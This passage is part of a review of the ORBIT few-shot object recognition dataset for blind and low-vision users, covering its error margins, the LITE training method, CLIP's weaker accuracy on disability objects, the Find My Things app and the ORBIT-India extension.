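Shrinking the frames lowered accuracy considerably. Bronskill and colleagues found a way to train on frames of 224 by 224 pixels, and with the same ResNet-18 network, ProtoNets' accuracy on cluttered videos rose from 50.3% to 61.4%. FineTuner's rose only from 53.7% to 56.7%, so ProtoNets, which had come last in the first results in 2021, overtook FineTuner, which had come first. The low scores in 2021 were at least partly due to the lack of detail in the small frames, though Massiceti and colleagues had taken the scores as a sign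 that few-shot methods needed new ideas.

The model must always pick one of the user's objects, so a recognizer in everyday use could announce "keys" when pointed at a shelf with no keys on it. The benchmark barely measures such false alarms because the target is nearly always in view. Since December 2022, the rules in the project's code repository, Massiceti's *ORBIT Dataset*, have excluded the few frames where the target is out of view.

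### What 17 people can show

The benchmark averages its scores over videos rather than people, so users who filmed more clutter videos count for more in the clutter score. One test user (P204 in the dataset) filmed an average of 9.9 clutter videos per object, while the other 16 averaged about 1.4. Every test user has at least five objects, so P204 accounts for at least a sixth of the clutter score, compared with an equal share of 6%. Massiceti and colleagues acknowledge that this probably skews the results slightly and suggest also reporting each user's score.

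The confidence intervals, which are the margins of error around each average, have a more serious problem. For example, ProtoNets' video accuracy in clutter was 59.93% ± 2.48. The 17 test users supplied 300 clutter videos. To save memory, the researchers personalized each model with a random selection of clips from the context set. They repeated this five times per user in case the selection mattered, and scored all of that user's target videos each time. This produced 1,500 scores from only 300 videos and 17 people.

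A short calculation from the paper's tables shows that the published interval treats all 1,500 scores as independent. When each score is simply right or wrong, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of independent scores. With *p* = 0.5993 and *n* = 1,500, the margin is 2.48 points, exactly the published figure. With *n* = 300 it is about 5.5 points. The five repetitions are not perfect copies of one another, so the right margin for these 300 videos lies somewhere between the two.

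Even 5.5 points would understate the uncertainty for new users, because videos by one person resemble each other. If a user's home is dark, all of that user's videos will be worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same two errors in tests of language models: pooling repeated answers to one question, and ignoring that questions come in related groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, correcting for the groups tripled the standard error.

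Few-shot research has a version of this problem. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that the field's usual confidence intervals measure how much results would vary if researchers drew new tasks from the same images, not if they collected new images. On a test set of 840 texture images, one model's margin of error grew from 0.52 to 4.50 points when each image could appear in only one task.

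Massiceti and colleagues don't report the figures needed to calculate a proper margin for new users, so the estimate here assumes that frame accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points. That is plausible when the average is about 50% and some users are at 25%. The margin for an average over 17 people would then be nearly 8 points, whereas the published margins for frame accuracy in clutter are below 2. The 8-point estimate is rough, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas for samples smaller than a few hundred.

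The large effects probably survive this correction. All four models did much worse in clutter than on clean videos of the same people's objects, and MAML's drop of 27 points after training on Meta-Dataset is too big to be explained by the choice of users. The order of the four models in clutter is less certain, because they are only 3.4 points apart. Testing them on the same videos makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a different group of 17 users could easily have changed which model came first.

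## How the dataset was received, reused and extended

### Training on larger frames

In 2021, the best model correctly identified the object in 53.73% of frames in ORBIT's clutter videos. The project's code repository now lists a score of 75.38%. Much of the improvement came from using larger images, which Bronskill and colleagues made practical with a training method called LITE (Large Image and Task Episodic training).

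The obstacle was memory, because meta-training involves storing the network's intermediate results for every picture in a user's context set to calculate how each parameter contributed to the network's errors. The memory required grows with the number of pictures and the area of each one, so going from 84 to 224 pixels a side multiplies it by about seven.

LITE still runs every context picture through the network, but keeps the intermediate results for only a few random ones. This works because most few-shot methods combine a user's pictures by adding up their contributions. ProtoNets, for example, averages the features of all the pictures of her keys. If *n* pictures contribute *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, and their sum is *e*, the correction to the network's parameters depends on

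*L*′(*e*) × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

Here *L*′(*e*) is how strongly the error responds to the sum, and each *g* is how strongly one picture's contribution responds to the parameters. Calculating *L*′(*e*) takes little memory because it needs only the finished sum. The *g* terms use nearly all the memory, so LITE calculates a random *h* of them and multiplies their total by *n*/*h*. With 160 pictures and *h* = 16, it adds up 16 terms and multiplies by ten. Any single estimate is somewhat off, but the average over many random choices is the true value. Training on just 16 pictures would be cruder, because *L*′(*e*) would reflect only those 16.

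The approximation reduces accuracy somewhat. On small images from the Meta-Dataset part of another benchmark, Simple CNAPs, a variant of CNAPs, scored 68.4% with the full calculation and 63.6% with LITE. It scored 73.9% with LITE and 224-pixel images, so the larger images more than made up for the loss.

On ORBIT, Bronskill and colleagues changed the frame size and the feature extractor separately. The table gives frame accuracy in clutter.

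| | 84 pixels, ResNet-18 | 224 pixels, ResNet-18 | 224 pixels, EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineTuner | 53.7% | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| MAML | 51.7% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| ProtoNets | 50.3% | 61.4% | 66.3% |
| CNAPs | 51.5% | 58.2% | 63.3% |
| Simple CNAPs | 53.9% | 57.5% | 65.6% |

EfficientNet-B0, a newer image network with about a third of ResNet-18's parameters, added 5 to 8 points. For FineTuner and Simple CNAPs, it made a bigger difference than frame size. FineTuner and MAML could also use large frames without LITE, so only part of the progress in the table depends on LITE.

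### The 2022 challenge

A public competition on ORBIT drew 12 submissions in 2022. The winners, from Huawei and two Canadian universities, describe their entry in a short paper. Gu, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving ProtoNet for Few-Shot Video Object Recognition*, started from ProtoNets with EfficientNet-B0 and raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 71.69% with four changes:

- An extra network layer adjusts each prototype in light of the user's other objects, which pushes similar ones apart (2.9 points).
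- The model takes clips evenly from each teaching video. Random selection had covered long videos too thinly and short ones too heavily (1.5 points).
- The researchers trained on altered copies of the clips as well as the originals (0.9 points).
- An edge detector looks for frames that show only a bare surface, and the model ignores clips made up mostly of these (0.1 points).

The overall gain of 8% given in the paper's text is relative to the starting score and equals 5.4 percentage points. Gu and colleagues also reran the official ProtoNets code with its default settings and got 63.27%, three points below the published score. They then matched the published score with their own version. A difference of one or two points between methods on ORBIT may therefore come from details of the code.

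The repository announces another challenge for 2024, at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, but lists no winners or winning scores for any year.

### From 54% to 75%

In December 2022, Massiceti and colleagues changed the benchmark's rules. A model now learns each test user's objects 50 times instead of five, from different selections of their clean videos. It names the object in 200 random frames of each clutter video instead of every frame. Frames without the object no longer count, nor do videos with fewer than 50 usable frames. Frame accuracy is the only remaining measure.

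The scores of 53.73% and 75.38% come from different tests, methods, networks and frame sizes. Comparing the published ProtoNets results gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed.

| ProtoNets in clutter | Frame accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 84-pixel frames, ResNet-18 | 50.3% | |
| 224-pixel frames | 61.4% | +11.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 66.3% | +4.9 |
| New rules, teaching frames taken evenly | 67.9% | +1.6 |
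| ViT-B-32, a larger network pretrained on more pictures | 73.5% | +5.6 |
| A different measure of distance to the prototypes | 75.4% | +1.9 |

Larger frames account for about 11 of the 25 points and better pretrained networks for about 10. The easier rules probably added little, because few frames lacked the object and the rules were introduced together with even sampling of the teaching videos, which alone had gained Gu and colleagues 1.5 points. The split is approximate, since the same step added 1.2 points for Simple CNAPs and 4.4 for CNAPs.

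The new rules also narrow the published margins of error, which were already too small. With EfficientNet-B0, ProtoNets' margin shrank from 1.8 points to 0.56. That is about the reduction the usual formula gives for ten times as many scores (a factor of √10, or about 3.2), but the scores still come from the same 17 test users.

In the repository's results, FineTuner with CLIP's image network, which had never trained on ORBIT, scored 71.31% after learning only from each test user's own clean videos. ProtoNets with the same network scored 73.95% after meta-training on ORBIT. If the two methods are otherwise about equally good, meta-training on other blind people's videos added less than three percentage points. ORBIT is harder to replace as a test than as training data, because the test needs videos that blind people filmed themselves.

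### What five pictures did for CLIP

Massiceti and colleagues used ORBIT only for testing in their study of CLIP, published at CVPR in 2024. CLIP had to pick an object's name from a list without being given any example pictures. Averaged over 25 versions of CLIP, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on pictures taken by blind users, from ORBIT and VizWiz, than on two collections of web pictures. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

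That comparison mixes the effects of unusual objects and poor pictures, which the researchers could separate using ORBIT's disability objects and quality labels. Poor lighting lowered accuracy by an estimated 23 points, blur by 11, and occlusion and odd viewpoints by 9 each. Bad framing appeared to raise accuracy, probably because the badly framed pictures were mostly close-ups from the start of a video. Most of these problems affected accuracy no more for disability objects than for other objects.

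The researchers measured the effect of the objects themselves by testing CLIP on a disability object among 19 ordinary ones, then on an ordinary object among 19 others. They also tried two remedies. One added GPT-4 descriptions of each object, and the other replaced the object names with prototypes that CLIP's image network made from five example pictures of each object.

| | Names only | GPT-4 descriptions | Five pictures |
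|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos, disability objects | 41.8% | 50.1% | 86.2% |
| Clean videos, other objects | 58.9% | 57.0% | 88.3% |
| Clutter videos, disability objects | 25.8% | 34.2% | 54.5% |
| Clutter videos, other objects | 50.9% | 49.4% | 69.1% |

With names only, the gap was 17.1 points on clean videos and 25.1 on clutter videos. (The paper's text gives 21.1 for clean videos, but that is the average of the two.) Five pictures nearly closed the gap on clean videos but left one of 14.6 points on clutter videos, and using 40 didn't help further. On clutter videos, descriptions narrowed the gap almost as much as pictures did, though accuracy with descriptions was far lower. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that CLIP hasn't learned what the names mean. Disability objects appear 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary ones in the captions of three large training collections.

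The weakness carried over to other systems that use CLIP. The image generator DALL-E 2 produced 74 correct pictures out of 80 for ten ordinary objects, but 18 for ten disability objects. A request for a "Victor Reader Stream", a talking-book player, produced pictures of books and rivers.

CLIP is now an old model, and there seem to be no published ORBIT scores for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. These much stronger models may have learned to recognize a liquid level indicator. There also seem to be no independent assessments of ORBIT by accessibility researchers. Massiceti co-wrote the papers on LITE, CLIP, Find My Things and ORBIT-India, so the 2022 challenge is the clearest case of outsiders training and testing models on the dataset rather than just citing it.

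### Find My Things

Find My Things is the app the ORBIT team had told collectors it would build. Morrison and colleagues designed it with eight blind or low-vision people aged 14 to 25, who attended three day-long workshops over four months.

A user teaches the app to recognise her keys by filming them four times. She starts by touching the keys with the phone, so that the app can mark their position in space, and then draws the phone back, much as ORBIT's collectors did. She turns the keys and uses a table, a chair and the floor as backgrounds. The app tells her which way to move if the keys leave the picture, but otherwise stays quiet because the young designers found constant guidance stressful. It then picks 20 frames from each video and averages their features into a prototype, which takes about three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro.

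To find her keys, she chooses them from her list and sweeps the phone around the room. The app compares many parts of each frame with the prototype and reacts only if a part is similar enough. This lets it stay silent when the keys aren't there, which a model in the benchmark can't do. When it finds them, it guides her with beeps that get faster and higher in pitch as she approaches.

The team ran about 790 experiments on ORBIT to choose a model, measuring speed as well as accuracy. ProtoNets with CLIP's image network reached 74.8% frame accuracy, against 69.8% with EfficientNet-B0, but was far too slow on a phone. The team then tested the ten best candidates on videos from the app. For five of those, team members also searched for objects with a phone in each hand. By then the team no longer considered the numerical differences meaningful, and it picked the final model, which uses EfficientNet-B0,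 by how well it worked in use.

ORBIT's quality labels also shaped the instructions for users. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 90.5% when every teaching frame was perfect to 97.0% when 80% of the frames were both blurred and badly framed, probably because the pictures a user takes while searching have the same faults. Blind users therefore have little reason to worry about filming perfectly. Taking more than 20 frames per video lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

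Fifteen people tried the app at home, following a set of finding tasks and then using it freely for a week. They made 116 attempts, of which 86 ran without a technical error. In 71 of the 86 (83%), the participant found the object and said the app had helped at least somewhat. If the attempts with technical errors count as failures, the rate is 61%. When the object was in view and within four meters, the app located it correctly 72.4% of the time. It confused a white charger with a piece of white fluff, and had trouble with a white earbud on a white tile. Teaching took 2.4 minutes per object on average, but fell to about a minute after three or four objects.

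Twelve of the 15 participants felt more confident about finding their things with the app. But the study didn't compare the app with searching by hand, and participants arranged the scenes for the set tasks themselves. The app is also weak at telling similar things apart, one of the jobs that motivated teachable recognizers, so it may not distinguish a user's keys from her partner's. In early tests, models that had to distinguish similar things, such as a red and a green marker, gave wrong answers with high confidence. Morrison and colleagues therefore encourage users to teach the app things that look different, like keys and a wallet.

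Morrison and colleagues state that they trained the app's feature extractor on ORBIT. Wen, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Find My Things*, repeat this and say the app is built on the dataset and on advances in few-shot learning. By October 2024 the app was available to the public in Seeing AI, according to Microsoft Research's *Find My Things* (2024). The article credits ORBIT with helping the researchers develop the app. The public version probably also benefits from ORBIT, but the article doesn't specify whether it still runs the model trained on the dataset.

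### ORBIT-India

Most of ORBIT's collectors lived in rich English-speaking countries. Gesu India of Swansea University led an extension to India, working with Massiceti, Morrison, Grayson and others. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) describes 587 videos (105,243 images) of 76 objects from 12 blind or low-vision people. The team collected the videos between July and December 2023 and released them in July 2024.

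Collectors filmed with a modified version of Find My Things. More than 90% of smartphone users in India have Android phones, so the team moved the app from the iPhone to Android and offered it in Hindi as well as English. Only one of the 12 collectors used it in Hindi. The app still needed a fairly good phone, and half of the collectors reported that it overheated their phone or drained the battery.

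The team asked each person for eight videos of each of ten objects, 80 videos in all, the same as in ORBIT's difficult first phase. Four people filmed ten or more objects, five filmed only one or two, and the others filmed seven to nine. The team gave generous support, with daily email reminders, feedback within two days and weekend audio calls during which people filmed together. Pay was low. The work took 3.5 hours on average, and collectors could choose either 500 rupees (about £5) or six months' use of the app's finding feature.

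Some of the objects are distinctive: a *belan* (rolling pin), a bangle, a steel drinking glass, hair oil and an Indian banknote. The man who filmed the *belan* expected an ordinary app to call it a stick. Most of the rest are earphones, chargers, glasses and other things people everywhere own, although the homes differ. Toothbrushes, for example, sometimes stand near the kitchen sink. India and colleagues compared these scenes with 100 random images from ORBIT, so their account of the differences is impressionistic. They contrast ORBIT's Alexa speakers, AirPods and Amazon remotes with the Android and OnePlus devices in the Indian videos, but their own object list includes an Alexa, AirPods Pro and an Amazon remote.

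Personal information, such as family photographs and certificates, appeared in 3,995 images (3.80%). It was more common in clutter videos (6.50%) than in clean ones (2.75%). India and colleagues attribute the low overall figure to the collectors' caution. But they also asked collectors to film again if a video contained a lot of personal information, so the figure understates how often it was filmed. Collectors differed in what they regarded as private. One avoided filming keys in case a number on them was legible, while another knowingly submitted trophies showing his name and work address. Gesu India spent 300 hours checking, masking and labelling the images.

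The 12 collectors, nine of them men, were between 18 and 37 years old and all lived in cities. The videos are also tidier than ORBIT's, because the team asked for new ones when the light was poor or a hand covered the object. India and colleagues acknowledge that such a small group can't represent the country, and suggest using the videos to adapt existing models or as a starting point for larger collections.

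The ORBIT-India team did not test whether the new videos improve recognition. A teachable recognizer should in principle learn a *belan* from four videos even if its developers never saw one. If it does, Indian training data may matter less than the project assumes. ORBIT-India uses the same file structure as ORBIT, so researchers could run an ORBIT-trained model on it with little extra work. The seven people who filmed at least seven objects each would be enough for a rough first comparison.
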